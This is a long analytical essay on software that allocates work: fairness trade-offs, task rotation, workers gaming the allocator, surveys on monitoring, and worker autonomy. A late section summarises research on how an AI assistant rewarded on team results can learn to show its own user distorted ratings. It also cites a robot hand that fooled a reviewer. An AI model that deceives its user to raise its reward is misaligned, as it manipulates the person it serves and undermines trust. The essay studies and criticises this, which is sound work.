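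Another approach multiplies scores instead of adding them. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for financial analysts who check suspected errors in trading data. Each analyst's plan gets three scores. The first is the probability of finishing the tasks in the time available, with more weight on urgent tasks. The second is the average chance that a suspected error is real, because analysts presumably find false alarms tedious. The third is the analyst's own rating of each type of task. The software multiplies the three scores for each analyst, then multiplies the results across the team.

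Multiplying the satisfaction scores instead of adding them gives very low scores more weight. In the example, the product is 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 under the output plan and 9 × 7 × 8 = 504 under the preference plan. A's score of 2 under the output plan lowers the whole product, so C's high score offsets it much less than it would in a sum.

Duckworth and colleagues tested the system on simulated data for 65 tasks and ten analysts, modelled on working conditions at one of the world's ten largest asset management firms. They compared it with two simulated managers. One always chose the most efficient analyst until that person was overloaded, and the other gave everyone about the same number of tasks. The software made it at least ten million times more likely that all ten analysts would finish. This is less dramatic than it sounds because the measure multiplies ten probabilities, so a fivefold rise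 in each analyst's chance of finishing raises the product almost ten-million-fold.

The software also narrowed the gap between the best and worst individual allocations, even when it optimised only for finishing the work, because a plan that overloads one excellent analyst is unlikely to be finished. Part of the gain in fairness therefore came without any loss to the business. But the test used simulated preference scores, and nobody measured whether real analysts were happier. In this design, a manager makes the final allocation and can change the software's proposal.

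An older system applied a weight to rest. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness*, proposed software that advises crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs, when to work and when to take a break. It calculates an index for each worker:

φ − (q + Q) × m × μ

Here q is the worker's backlog, and Q is a measure that grows when the worker rests while tasks are waiting. The worker's mood, m, runs from 0 to 1, and μ is the most the worker can do in one period. The platform's operator sets φ, the weight on rest. The software recommends work when the index is negative and a break otherwise. In simulations using the productivity records of 5,547 real workers, the software achieved 89% of the task completion rate of non-stop work with 69% of the effort.

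Most of that gain probably comes from the simulation's assumptions. Yu and colleagues drew each mood at random, evenly between 0 and 1, and made output proportional to mood. Under those assumptions, a worker who skips the 31% of periods with the worst moods loses only 0.31², or about 10%, of the output. Real moods may affect output much less, or depend on the work itself. The system also needs mood data, which the researchers suggested collecting from workers' own reports or from software that reads their faces. The Platform Work Directive would now forbid both methods on a platform in the EU.

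### Floors and the price of fairness

If the employer only gives satisfaction a weight, a large enough gain in output can outweigh any amount of misery. A floor on each worker's satisfaction prevents this. If the employer rules out every plan that leaves anyone's satisfaction below 5, only the preference plan passes, and output falls from 22 to 20, a loss of 9.1%.

Researchers call this loss the price of fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) traces the term to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, and defines it as the relative loss compared with the plan with the largest total. A survey, *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023), uses a ratio instead, which in the example would be 22/20, or 1.1. Both works measure the total and fairness by the benefits people receive. The example applies the idea to a case where the total measures output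 and the floor protects satisfaction.

In this team, any floor above 2 and up to 7 produces the same plan, the preference plan, but a floor of 8 rules out all six plans. An employer who promises a floor therefore needs a rule for days when no plan meets it, such as hiring help or leaving a task until the next day.

The loss can also be far greater than 9.1%. Cao and colleagues find that it is small when the group is small and its members have similar prospects. For two people who could gain equally, one common form of fairness reduces the total by at most 6.7%. The possible loss is greatest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. The loss in output is also large when a worker is hard to replace. If A produced 80 units on task 2 instead of 8, the output plan would yield 94 units and the floor would reduce that by 79%. An employer with only one person who can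 restart the power supply therefore has a much better reason to override that person's wishes than an insurer has to override those of one of its sixty claims handlers.

*Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) describes a method that keeps the group's average outcome above a threshold and otherwise follows people's preferences. The software takes people in a random order and gives each person their favourite place that is still free, as long as it can still assign everyone else in a way that keeps the average above the threshold. People with no strong preference among the places still open to them wait until the end, when the software places them wherever they raise the average most.

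With a threshold of 20 units in the example, all three workers get their favourite task, whoever chooses first. With a threshold of 21, only the output plan meets it, so A gets task 2, A's least favourite, even when A chooses first. Whether a right to choose has any value therefore depends on how much choice the threshold leaves.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on data about 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. They predicted each family's chance of employment within 90 days in every available location, and inferred its preferences from the places that similar families tended to leave. When the threshold was too low to interfere with preferences, the predicted employment rate was 41%, and 25% of families got one of their top three locations. At the highest possible threshold, predicted employment rose to 52%, but only 15% of families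 got a top-three location.

In the places where the resettlement agency had sent them, 34% of the families found work, so the low threshold improved on existing practice for employment while still giving weight to what families seemed to want. Part of the remaining conflict was among the families, who tended to want the same places (their preferences had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another). A family's preferences had almost no correlation with its own job prospects, and the researchers suggest telling families where they are likely to find work before they choose. An employer could similarly show workers which tasks the software predicts they will do well.

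A second test, with 1,000 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee, had a steeper trade-off. Raising the threshold to its maximum increased the average predicted test score by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the share of pupils in one of their top three schools fell from 42% to 10%. A planner who looked only at the scores would see a modest improvement and miss the fall in the share of pupils at schools they preferred.

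### Taking turns

Work repeats, so A need not do task 2 every day. If the team alternates between the output plan and the preference plan, output averages 21 and A's satisfaction averages 5.5. That output is 4.5% below the maximum, about half the loss under the daily floor. The employer can reduce the loss further by using the preference plan on only three days out of seven, which gives A an average of exactly 5 and raises average output to 21.1.

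The average doesn't show the days on which A's satisfaction is 2. If task 2 is just tedious, A may only want a fair share of it over the week. But if it involves talking to bereaved families, A may not recover on Tuesday from Monday's conversations, and a daily limit or a limit on consecutive days would protect A better.

Full rotation, in which everyone does every task equally often, is the simplest rule and needs no profiles. In the example, output under full rotation averages 18.3, a sixth below the maximum. The workers share the unpleasant work almost equally, with satisfaction averaging 5.3 for A and 5 each for B and C. But their total satisfaction, 15.3, is lower than under the output plan, because C spends two days in three away from the only task C likes.

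Highsmith proves a general version of this result for foster-care agencies, many of which rotate cases to keep workloads equal. Over a long enough period, rotation almost certainly leaves workers with cases they could swap to everyone's benefit. For example, one caseworker might want to work with teenagers and another with families who live nearby.

Highsmith proposes an artificial market in place of rotation. Workers state their preferences and receive budgets of play money, which the software uses to buy them chances of getting particular kinds of future case. It shrinks the budget of anyone who would get more than an equal share of the work and enlarges the budget of anyone who would get less. The shares are equal on average but not in every period. A typical American caseworker, who gets about 14 cases a quarter, could expect to be within about four cases of an equal share. The agency's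 results could improve or worsen, depending on whether workers prefer the cases they handle well. B, for example, prefers task 2 but is much better at task 1.

Baron and colleagues propose letting each child-protection investigator keep the equal share of high-risk and low-risk cases that rotation would give them, or exchange some of one kind for the other. The software sets each investigator's exchange rates to draw them towards the cases they handle well. In simulations, this reduced unnecessary foster placements by up to 14% and left fewer maltreated children at home. No investigator was worse off than under rotation, and 26% gained at least 10% in welfare. The plan that ignored investigators' preferences would have improved the agency's results further, but this proposal still achieved a large part of that improvement.

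### Why a worker might hide a skill

A could get task 1 without any of these remedies by producing less on task 2. The software chooses the output plan because it expects 8 units from A on task 2, which brings that plan's total to 8 + 9 + 5 = 22, compared with 20 for the preference plan. If A's recorded output on task 2 falls below 6, the output plan's total drops below 20 and the software gives A task 1.

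A can get the other plan just by working slowly on task 2 for a while. The team then produces 20 units instead of 22, and the software reports that it has found the best possible plan. A could in principle get the same result by raising output on task 1 above 12, but it is much easier to fake low output than high output. B also prefers the other plan, so the two could share the effort. If A holds back by slightly more than one unit on task 2 and B does the same on task 1, the plan changes and neither record looks suspicious.

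*Dynamic Matching and Allocation of Tasks* (2016) has a similar example, in which a planner tests two workers on two tasks and then assigns them by their results. Both workers prefer the task that pays more. The worker who would otherwise be assigned the lower-paying task does best by making no effort on it during the test. Ines could do the same to get fewer fire calls, but the families on the line would suffer for it.

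Workers can also mislead the software by misreporting what they like. Suppose the employer gives satisfaction a weight of 0.2, which is too low to move A off task 2 if A answers honestly. If A exaggerates, rating task 1 as 10 instead of 9 and task 2 as 0 instead of 2, the preference plan scores 25 and the output plan 24.8, so A gets task 1. Colleagues who answered honestly may then see less reason to keep doing so.

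Avoiding this problem entirely means giving up something else. Highsmith proves that no method can simultaneously guarantee that workers have no mutually beneficial trades left, that their workloads are equal in the long run, and that none of them can gain by lying. In large organisations with varied tasks, Highsmith's artificial market leaves most workers little to gain by lying, at least when every task counts equally towards the workload.

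Under the method of Acharya and colleagues, people do best by stating their preferences honestly. But its job predictions rely on facts such as age and education, which a family cannot easily change. In a workplace, the software predicts a worker's output from data the worker produces, so a worker can still gain by working slowly, even if the method rewards honest answers.

Employers can reduce the incentive to hide skill by rewarding it. They could pay a bonus for task 2. The output plan produces 2 extra units and lowers A and B's combined satisfaction by 8 units, so the firm can compensate both and still gain if it can make up each lost unit of satisfaction for less than 0.25 units of output, the same threshold as for the weight. Employers could also give strong performers more choice over later tasks. Closer monitoring might catch A working slowly, but it adds to the privacy problem, and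 even a very attentive supervisor may be unable to tell whether a worker is holding back or having a bad week.

### Why a benefit to society enters as a proxy

Software described as maximising a benefit to society has to use a proxy for vᵢⱼ, because nobody can supply the true figure. Calculating the true benefit of giving task 1 to A would require knowing how everyone affected would fare if A did the task and if B did it. Some of these effects are years away. Only one of the two workers will do the task, so nobody can observe the other result. Even with perfect forecasts, somebody would have to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

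Child protection has all of these difficulties. Michigan's investigators should remove a child from home only if the child would otherwise suffer further maltreatment. If they remove the child, nobody can find out what would have happened at home. If they leave the child there, Baron and colleagues count a new investigation within six months as a sign of maltreatment. This measure misses abuse that nobody reports or that begins later, and it includes some unfounded reports. The researchers can estimate how investigators differ in their rates of unnecessary removals without knowing the true rates. But the agency still has to decide how bad an unnecessary removal is compared with a missed case of abuse, and that decision could change which investigator a family gets.

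The refugee study uses a job within 90 days as its measure of success, which is reasonable because early employment is a central aim of the American resettlement programme. But a family in a town with plenty of short-term warehouse work would score well even if the parents could have found better-paid jobs elsewhere after six months of English lessons. Software that maximises the 90-day figure would keep choosing such towns, and its results would not show that the parents had missed better-paid work.

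A proxy that counts only today's output also leaves out learning. Suppose B's output on task 2 starts at 5 and rises by a quarter of a unit with each day of practice, while A and C can't improve further. The preference plan produces 2 units less than the output plan on the first day, but it catches up on the ninth, when B reaches 7. By the seventeenth day it has made up the whole loss, and the team is better off from then on. Software that maximises each day's output separately never gives B the practice, so the team misses this gain. The omission seems to matter in practice, because in the talent market that Cowgill and colleagues studied, the matches that scored lower on the firm's measure were the ones that helped workers grow.

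Imperfect proxies can still be useful. A supervisor who allocates work by hand also relies on proxies, such as who looks busy. The number of unnecessary foster placements is close to what the public cares about, so a plan that reduces it by 14% probably does some good. A proxy is a weaker guide when it is easy to collect but only loosely related to the goal, like the number of claims an insurer closes. The two best plans in the example differ by only 2 units. If B's haste on task 1 leads to complaints, and the harm to customers exceeds those 2 units, the output plan reduces the benefit it is supposed to maximise.

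Workers are also part of society, so a total that covered everyone would include the satisfaction of A, B and C along with the benefit to customers. Leaving their satisfaction out gives it a weight of zero. An employer may have good reasons to give it a low weight, for example if task 2 keeps a hospital running. Whether those reasons justify overriding A is a moral question, which the employer cannot avoid by calling the output plan best for society.

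## Autonomy: when a recommendation becomes an order

When a system overrides a worker's decision, how much she loses depends on how much control she already had over her work and which kind of control the system takes away. Critics usually call this a loss of autonomy. The word has at least four meanings, and a system can give a worker more autonomy in one sense and less in another.

### Four meanings of autonomy

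In one sense, autonomy means having acceptable options. Ines has it if she can choose among several claims and at least one is tolerable. Her autonomy gains little from a choice between two house-fire claims, or from a right to refuse if she would lose her job for using it.

Autonomy can also mean authority over how to do the work. *The duality of algorithmic management* (Meijerink and Bondarouk, 2021) defines job autonomy as workers' freedom to control aspects of their work. For Ines, that might include deciding whether to ring the family or the builder first, and how long to stay on the phone.

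Freedom from manipulation concerns how other people influence a worker's choices. If Ines's supervisor tells her that the fire calls are hers today, he openly limits her options. If he falsely tells her that nobody else is free, she still makes a choice, but she bases it on a false belief that he gave her.

Finally, autonomy can mean being able to act on one's own long-term aims. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) describes autonomy as the right and ability to make one's own decisions and life-plans. Ines wants a senior post, so a steady supply of subsidence files matters more to her than a free choice on any one morning.

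Suppose the insurer lets Ines pick any claim she likes but makes her read from a script on every call. She has more options but less say in how she does the work. Or suppose the software assigns her a subsidence file every Friday and she can't decline it. She loses the chance to choose an easier file that day, which she might have preferred, but she gets closer to the senior post.

*Unintended Consequences of Algorithmic Management*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, found a similar mixture among ride-hailing drivers in South Korea. It used trip records to follow drivers who joined or left a franchise that matches them with passengers automatically and doesn't let them choose which rides to accept. The drivers earned more under the franchise and spent less time cruising for passengers. The extra income could help a driver who is saving for something else. However, when drivers decided for themselves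 where to go, they followed surges in demand less closely than before, and this continued after they left the franchise. This suggests that the system changed their habits, though it is hard to tell from trip records whether they had lost a skill or stopped needing it.

Other systems make workers feel freer while increasing the platform's influence over them. *Selling the Self* (2025), a review of research on platform work, identifies three ways this happens. Platforms encourage workers to market themselves as products, to bring their whole personality into the job, and to pursue points and rewards as if work were a game. Workers see themselves as independent entrepreneurs, while the platform and its algorithms gain more control over their skills and time.

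Most studies of autonomy measure it by asking workers how much they feel they have. Workers can see their own options and working methods, so their answers are good evidence about those, but poor evidence about manipulation, because a worker can't report an influence she hasn't noticed.

Meijerink and Bondarouk argue that the same algorithm can restrict and enable workers at once, and that workers' reactions change the algorithm. For example, if handlers keep declining fire calls, the insurer may remove the decline button or hire someone who doesn't mind taking them.

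### From a ranked list to an order

A recommendation is a suggestion that the worker can decline without penalty. Many systems fall between a free choice and an order, and a firm can move a system from one to the other by changing a few settings. The table shows five steps the insurer could take.

| Step | What happens when Ines closes a claim | What it costs her to take a different one |
|---|---|---|
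| Ranked list | She sees ten waiting claims, with the software's preferred claim at the top | The time it takes to read down the list |
| Default | The preferred claim opens unless she picks another within 30 seconds | Some attention, and a quick decision |
| Refusal with a reason | The preferred claim opens, and she has to explain why she doesn't want it | A few minutes, and a record that her supervisor can read |
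| Refusal that lowers a score | The preferred claim opens, and each refusal reduces her acceptance rate | Worse tasks, pay or standing later |
| No refusal | The preferred claim opens, and there is no decline button | She cannot take a different one |

The ranked list is a recommendation, and so is the default if Ines has time to use the alternative. At the third step, declining starts to put her at a disadvantage. If explaining a refusal takes four minutes and she declines five claims in a day, she loses 20 minutes, almost as long as she needs for a burst pipe claim. She may then miss her daily target by one claim, and the leaderboard will not show why.

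When handlers are scored on how many claims they accept, a recommendation can become close to an order during the day. Suppose the insurer expects each handler to accept at least 95% of her last 40 claims. Ines can decline two of the 40 without consequences, but a third refusal puts her below the limit, so after two she has little choice but to accept. She will probably save those two refusals for the worst claims, so she may accept claims she dislikes even before she has used them.

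Platform workers often lose work or pay when they refuse a job. After Hurricane Ida flooded New York in 2021, delivery workers told a local reporter that apps such as Grubhub could lock them out if they objected to the distance or the number of trips, according to Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Plight of the Gig Worker*. Seonok Lee, in *The “AI Mode”*, found that food delivery platforms in the Netherlands and South Korea use both penalties and incentives to control riders' work. Losing an incentive can affect riders in much the same way as a penalty, for example when they rely on a bonus for accepting every order.

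The upper steps are also common in online platform work, which people do remotely through a website. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, 43% of the workers surveyed were under what the agency calls "comprehensive control". These workers are intensively monitored, given game-like rewards and disciplined based on their performance, and they have little say over their tasks, which the software or the client assigns.

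### When following the software becomes the default

A firm can also reach the third step without changing the software, if managers and colleagues come to expect people to follow it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each about the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and five were in what the researchers call management cases, where software scheduled work, allocated resources or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow.

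The doctors received recommendations too, but evaluating and overriding them was a normal part of their job. A radiologist said that humans still made the final call. In the management cases, people had to justify departing from the software's recommendations but needed to give little explanation for following them. A recruiting director, who also had the power to disagree, said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

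Suppose the recruiter thinks the software's candidate has a 60% chance of doing well and another candidate has a 70% chance. If colleagues would blame her three times as much for a failure when she had overridden the software, her expected blame is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if she follows it and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 if she doesn't. She would have to be more than 87% sure of her own candidate for overriding the software to carry less expected blame. If she follows the software to limit her blame, the firm hires the candidate she thinks is weaker and records that she agreed with the software.

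The same imbalance was clearest among the bankers, who had to explain the software's loan refusals to customers. One said that apparently similar customers got different answers and that he could only apologise. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain answerable for decisions that the software now makes. Ines would be in this position if a family complained about a slow settlement and her supervisor asked her to explain it, although she had never chosen the claim.

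Workers did not always comply. At a restaurant chain with automated scheduling, somebody came in to check that the crew were following the system. One crew member said they followed it for a while after each visit, then went back to doing what they wanted. He was bothered less by any single assignment than by a pattern in which one colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected the software favoured people who were faster or better, but he couldn't find out whether it did. Neither a right to decline one shift nor an explanation of it would have settled the question.

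He also missed talking to managers and other workers, because the system had taken over much of the coordination that used to require it. Losing these conversations affects a worker's longer-term aims, since people learn a trade and hear about better jobs partly through them. His experience may not be typical, since Eurofound's analysis of the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey found that automated task allocation was associated with more interaction with colleagues.

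A supply-chain analyst gave the managers' side of the argument, describing the frustration with people who ignored the system and did their own thing, which he said "breaks everything for everyone else." He has a point about any system that plans for a group. If Ines quietly works on the subsidence file while the software thinks she is taking fire calls, a family waits on the phone and Tomas may start on the same file. Her choice reduces her colleagues' options without their agreement.

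His argument is strongest against secretly ignoring the plan. If Ines uses the decline button, the software can recalculate within seconds and send the call to somebody else. That person still has to take the call, but nobody is left waiting because the plan was wrong. A firm that punishes people for declining gives them a reason to ignore the plan secretly, which is more disruptive. The insurer could instead allow each handler a few refusals a week without explanation, and ask for a reason only after that.

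The interviews show how compliance can become the norm but don't measure how often it does. Lee and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and only five described software acting as a manager. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

### Three groups of delivery riders

*Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* (Chan, Kyung and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested more directly what happens when workers get a choice. The researchers worked with one of the largest delivery riders' unions in Asia. They recruited members who were active every month on a food delivery app with about 60% of the local market, and randomly assigned them to three conditions.

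The algorithm assigned orders to one group of riders and gave them no choice. A second group chose from a list of orders that the algorithm recommended. The rest worked without the algorithm. The researchers compared delivery times and profit per distance travelled, and asked riders how proficient and autonomous they felt.

In Kyung's summary of *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than riders with assigned orders, but made a higher profit. They also reported feeling more proficient and more autonomous than either of the other groups. The researchers assigned riders to the groups at random, so the differences are unlikely to be due to more ambitious riders opting for the list.

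Riders in the third group, who worked without the algorithm, had the fewest restrictions from it, yet they felt less autonomous than riders who chose from its list. A long, unsorted set of orders may offer little choice to a rider who has to decide quickly at a red light. A short list of reasonable orders can make choosing easier, provided the platform doesn't leave out the ones the rider would have liked best. The rider's freedom then depends on who draws up the list, and the survey answers wouldn't show whether good orders had been left off it.

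Kyung's summary gives the direction of these results but not the number of riders or the size of the differences. It supports the claim that choice helped, but doesn't show how much choice added to riders' pay.

Profit per kilometre can rise while hourly earnings fall, so the choice of measure also matters. Suppose a rider with assigned orders completes three an hour, each 3 km long and worth €4 in profit. She makes €12 an hour, or €1.33 per kilometre. If choosing her own orders slows her to two and a half an hour but raises the profit on each to €4.50, her profit rises to €1.50 per kilometre but falls to €11.25 an hour. She might still prefer choosing, since she rides less and burns less fuel.

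The gain might not last if every rider could choose. When only a few riders have a list, they can take the short, well-paid orders and leave the long uphill ones to everyone else. If all riders had a list, somebody would still have to take the long orders, so the platform would have to pay more for unpopular orders or go back to assigning them. The experiment compared individual riders, so it provides little evidence on this. It does show that a platform can give riders a real choice while keeping its algorithm, though the drawbacks for the platform include slower deliveries.

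### What the surveys find

Surveys cover many more workers and kinds of software than one experiment can, but they don't establish what causes what. In a paper for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used a survey of all 27 EU countries and found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more work-related stress. The associations were strongest for software that directs how workers do their tasks and how fast they work. Workers subject to several practices at once tended to report worse conditions.

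Eurofound also found higher demands and more strain among employees under algorithmic management. It defines job strain as demands that exceed the resources a job provides, such as support and autonomy. The association with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for automated task allocation. Monitoring also worsened the effects of strain, as people in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement when they were monitored. Task allocation neither worsened nor reduced these effects.

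The two results can both be true because they measure different things. In one, the direction of work is the most harmful practice, and in the other, task allocation is the least harmful. Software that chooses Ines's next claim reduces her options, while software that sets what she says and how quickly she finishes reduces her authority over the work itself. A person can have little choice of task without being under much strain, especially if she handles each task in her own way. So it seems plausible that dictating method and pace does more damage than choosing the task, although neither survey compares the two in the same workers.

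Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that some kinds of digital monitoring and algorithmic management had no significant association with working conditions, but the full combination was generally associated with worse ones. Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the negative associations almost entirely in central and eastern EU countries, with generally neutral results in western ones. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions. A Norwegian survey published by the think tank FEPS fits this explanation, since employees with influence over decisions at work reported fewer negative consequences. But firms in different countries may also use the software for different jobs.

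The main difficulty with all these surveys is that firms don't install software at random. They often put it into jobs that were already fast, repetitive and closely supervised, because such work is easier to automate, so the survey results can be misleading.

A survey that ignores occupation can find much more stress among workers managed by software even if the software has no effect on anybody. Suppose half of 100 call-centre workers and a fifth of 100 legal staff are stressed, and software manages 60 of the call-centre workers and 10 of the legal staff. Of the 70 people with software, 32 (30 + 2) are stressed, or 46%. Of the 130 without it, 38 (20 + 18) are stressed, or 29%.

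Researchers can deal with this problem by comparing people in the same occupation, but they can't adjust for differences that nobody measured, such as a harsh manager who both buys the software and shouts at the staff. Stressed workers may also be more likely to notice that a program sets their pace. The surveys are still good evidence of where problems are concentrated, and an employer can use the differences between practices to decide what to investigate. But Ines's employer can't use them to work out how much her stress would fall if it switched off the rota software.

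### What studies of monitoring add

Electronic monitoring has been studied for longer, including in many experiments. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 independent samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.11 with stress, so it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in stress between people. Its correlation with performance was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), although employers mostly justify monitoring as a way to maintain performance. Counterproductive behaviour, such as browsing the internet instead of working, was slightly more common with monitoring.

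The averages combine systems with considerably different results. When the system gave workers feedback on their performance, the correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 and the correlation with stress was 0.27. Without feedback, neither was clearly different from zero. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. Ines's daily target and leaderboard are therefore more worrying than a clock that only records her hours.

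Siegel and colleagues found no association between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in field studies. They conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. That is reasonable, since five minutes of monitored work in a laboratory can't affect anyone's promotion. However, nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, while almost none of the field studies were, so part of the difference could come from stressful workplaces choosing to monitor more. Half of the studies also date from 2009 or earlier, long before the kinds of profiles described here existed.

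Very few of these studies measured autonomy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples but found only three studies, with 1,123 people in total, that compared how much autonomy workers felt they had with and without monitoring. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between monitoring and autonomy was −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.10. That range includes both a substantial loss of autonomy and a slight gain. The evidence on stress was firmer, with a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.19 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.23.

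Ravid and colleagues also found more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. In their view, monitoring is invasive partly because workers lose privacy and a sense of autonomy, and giving workers control over when and how it happens is one way to make it less invasive. Being able to pause a recording may therefore matter to a worker even if the employer ends up with nearly the same data.

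### Warehouse workers who preferred the algorithm

One experiment points in the opposite direction from most of this research. In 2019, Bai and colleagues studied 50 pickers, who collect ordered goods, at a Chinese warehouse in the online retailer Alibaba's network. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, half of them received each list of about 20 items from a manager, who appeared to have a say in it. The other half scanned a barcode and received their list on a device, apparently from an algorithm. In fact, an algorithm set the lists for both groups, and the researchers made sure the lists were equally difficult.

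Over two weeks and nearly 4,500 lists, pickers who believed an algorithm had assigned their work were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after adjustment for worker characteristics, time of day and workload. They also considered the process fairer, and the gain was largest among those most sensitive to fairness. A second field experiment gave similar results.

The 4,500 lists came from only 50 people, so one or two unusually fast pickers in a group of 25 could affect the result considerably. But the second experiment makes a fluke less likely, and the explanation is plausible. A manager who hands out work may have favourites, so a picker who gets a bad list may wonder whether the manager dislikes him. He has less reason to suspect this when the list comes from a barcode.

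This is good evidence that some workers would rather take orders from software than from a person. It doesn't show that they would rather take orders than choose, because neither group had a choice. Pickers had previously taken a printed list from a pile on a table, and neither group could still do this.

The fairness result may also depend on the software treating workers alike. The crew member at the restaurant chain distrusted his system because the same colleague kept getting the same station. When an algorithm uses profiles to give the lists of heavy items to the workers who carry them fastest, those workers may find it no fairer than a manager who has favourites.

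The experiment also shows how an employer could influence workers without changing their tasks, pay or options. Both groups got their work from the same source, but a difference in what they believed about that source raised output by about a sixth. An employer who maintained such a misleading impression to increase output would be manipulating workers, even if they reported being treated more fairly.

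### An assistant that learns to steer its user

People designed the misleading impression in the warehouse, but Swaminathan and Danks describe how software could come to create one without anyone designing it. They are concerned about an AI assistant that adapts to its user but is scored on an outside measure of success, such as the team's results.

Swaminathan and Danks use a medical example to explain what they call "compensation". An AI system helps a doctor diagnose patients, and its goal is accurate diagnosis. The doctor shares that goal but also wants to perform interesting surgery, so she tends to judge patients as sicker than they are. Many such systems learn by reinforcement, which means they try different outputs and repeat those that earn a higher reward. If the reward depends on the accuracy of the final diagnosis, the system can earn more by reporting that these patients are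 less sick than it estimates, because the doctor will adjust upwards.

The mathematics is short. Let *h* be the way the doctor actually behaves, *a* the honest report and *a′* a distorted one, and let R be the reward, which depends on both her behaviour and the report. Whenever

R(*h*, *a′*) > R(*h*, *a*)

the honest report is not the best one for the system to give, and training will tend to move it towards the distorted one. The inequality can hold even though honesty would earn the most with an ideal doctor. Nobody has to program the system to deceive her.

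The same thing could happen to Ines. Suppose an assistant rates how well each claim suits her, from 0 to 100, and is itself scored on how many claims the team closes. It estimates her match at 60 for the subsidence file and 70 for a fire call. Ines wants the promotion, so she adds 15 points to any subsidence file. If the assistant shows its actual estimates, she compares 75 with 70 and takes the subsidence file. If it shows 50 instead of 60, she compares 65 with 70 and takes the fire call. The team then closes more claims, which raises the assistant's score.

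Ines has the same list and the same buttons as before, and she can refuse any recommendation without penalty. In the table of five steps, this is the mildest kind of recommendation. She may well report high autonomy in a survey. Yet she is no longer free from manipulation and is less able to pursue the senior post, and she might conclude from the false ratings that she isn't much good at subsidence.

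Such a system may become unstable. If Ines notices that she keeps missing out on subsidence files, she may try harder to get them and add 25 points instead of 15. A displayed rating of 50 then no longer puts her off, so the assistant learns to show 40. Swaminathan and Danks call this an escalating compensation loop. They expect users who discover it to lose trust in the system and perhaps ignore even its good advice.

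One remedy is to have the assistant learn what Ines wants and adopt her goal. Swaminathan and Danks argue that this would reduce compensation but not eliminate it, because software can infer a person's goals only partially and with errors. An employer that bought the assistant to raise the team's total is also unlikely to let it pursue the separate career goals of sixty employees.

They describe compensation as inevitable for adaptive systems, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They show that distortion can increase a system's reward, and they give examples of AI systems deceiving people in other settings. One system learned to hover a robot hand in front of a ball so that a human reviewer would think the hand had grasped it. No example involves a workplace assistant that misled its own user to help a team. The argument applies to Ines only if the assistant can change what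 it shows her, receives its reward after she has chosen, and has enough data to learn how she reacts.

An employer can prevent at least one of these by training the match rating only for accuracy and showing Ines the team's needs as a separate figure. Her screen would show that her match rating for the subsidence file is 60 and that the team is short of people for fires. She might still take the fire call, but she would know she was taking it because the team needed people.

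Swaminathan and Danks think that even hidden compensation can be permissible, and give five conditions that are together sufficient. The first is good evidence that the user's values harm somebody. The second is a reasonable belief that the people harmed would consent to the compensation if they knew about it in advance. The third is that the outside goal is achievable and has much more moral weight than the user's own. The last two are that the system compensates no more than necessary and that it actively limits the bad effects of doing so.

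The doctor's case may well meet these conditions, because an unnecessary operation is a serious harm and most patients would want the system to prevent it. But the conditions concern the patient's consent, so they could permit a system to mislead a doctor who would never have agreed to it. Ines's case is much weaker, because letting her handle a subsidence file might delay a few claims slightly, and the number of claims closed is only a proxy for what customers need.

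Swaminathan and Danks also say that a system should not deceive anyone if there is another way to reach the moral goal. Most workplaces have another way, because a supervisor can assign the fire call. An open order takes away more of Ines's options than a distorted rating does, but it leaves her with accurate information. She can object to the order, ask for the next subsidence file in return, or look for a job where she would get one.

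## Whether a larger total can justify overriding a worker

If Ines's supervisor openly orders her to take the fire call, he does not mislead her, but he still sets her choice aside and owes her a reason. The usual reason is that the team, or the public, does better overall when she takes the call. The full argument has four premises:

1. The system really raises the total.
2. The total is a good for society and not only for the employer.
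3. Other people's gains can outweigh one person's loss.
4. The employer has the authority to impose that loss.

If all four premises are true, the employer may override Ines, but that conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

### Who gained from an assistant that learned from the best workers

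Few studies of real workplaces measure how the gains from task allocation are distributed among everyone affected, and the study of Michigan's child-protection offices did so only in simulations. Evidence from real workplaces is better for a related kind of system, which learns from a whole workforce and advises each worker.

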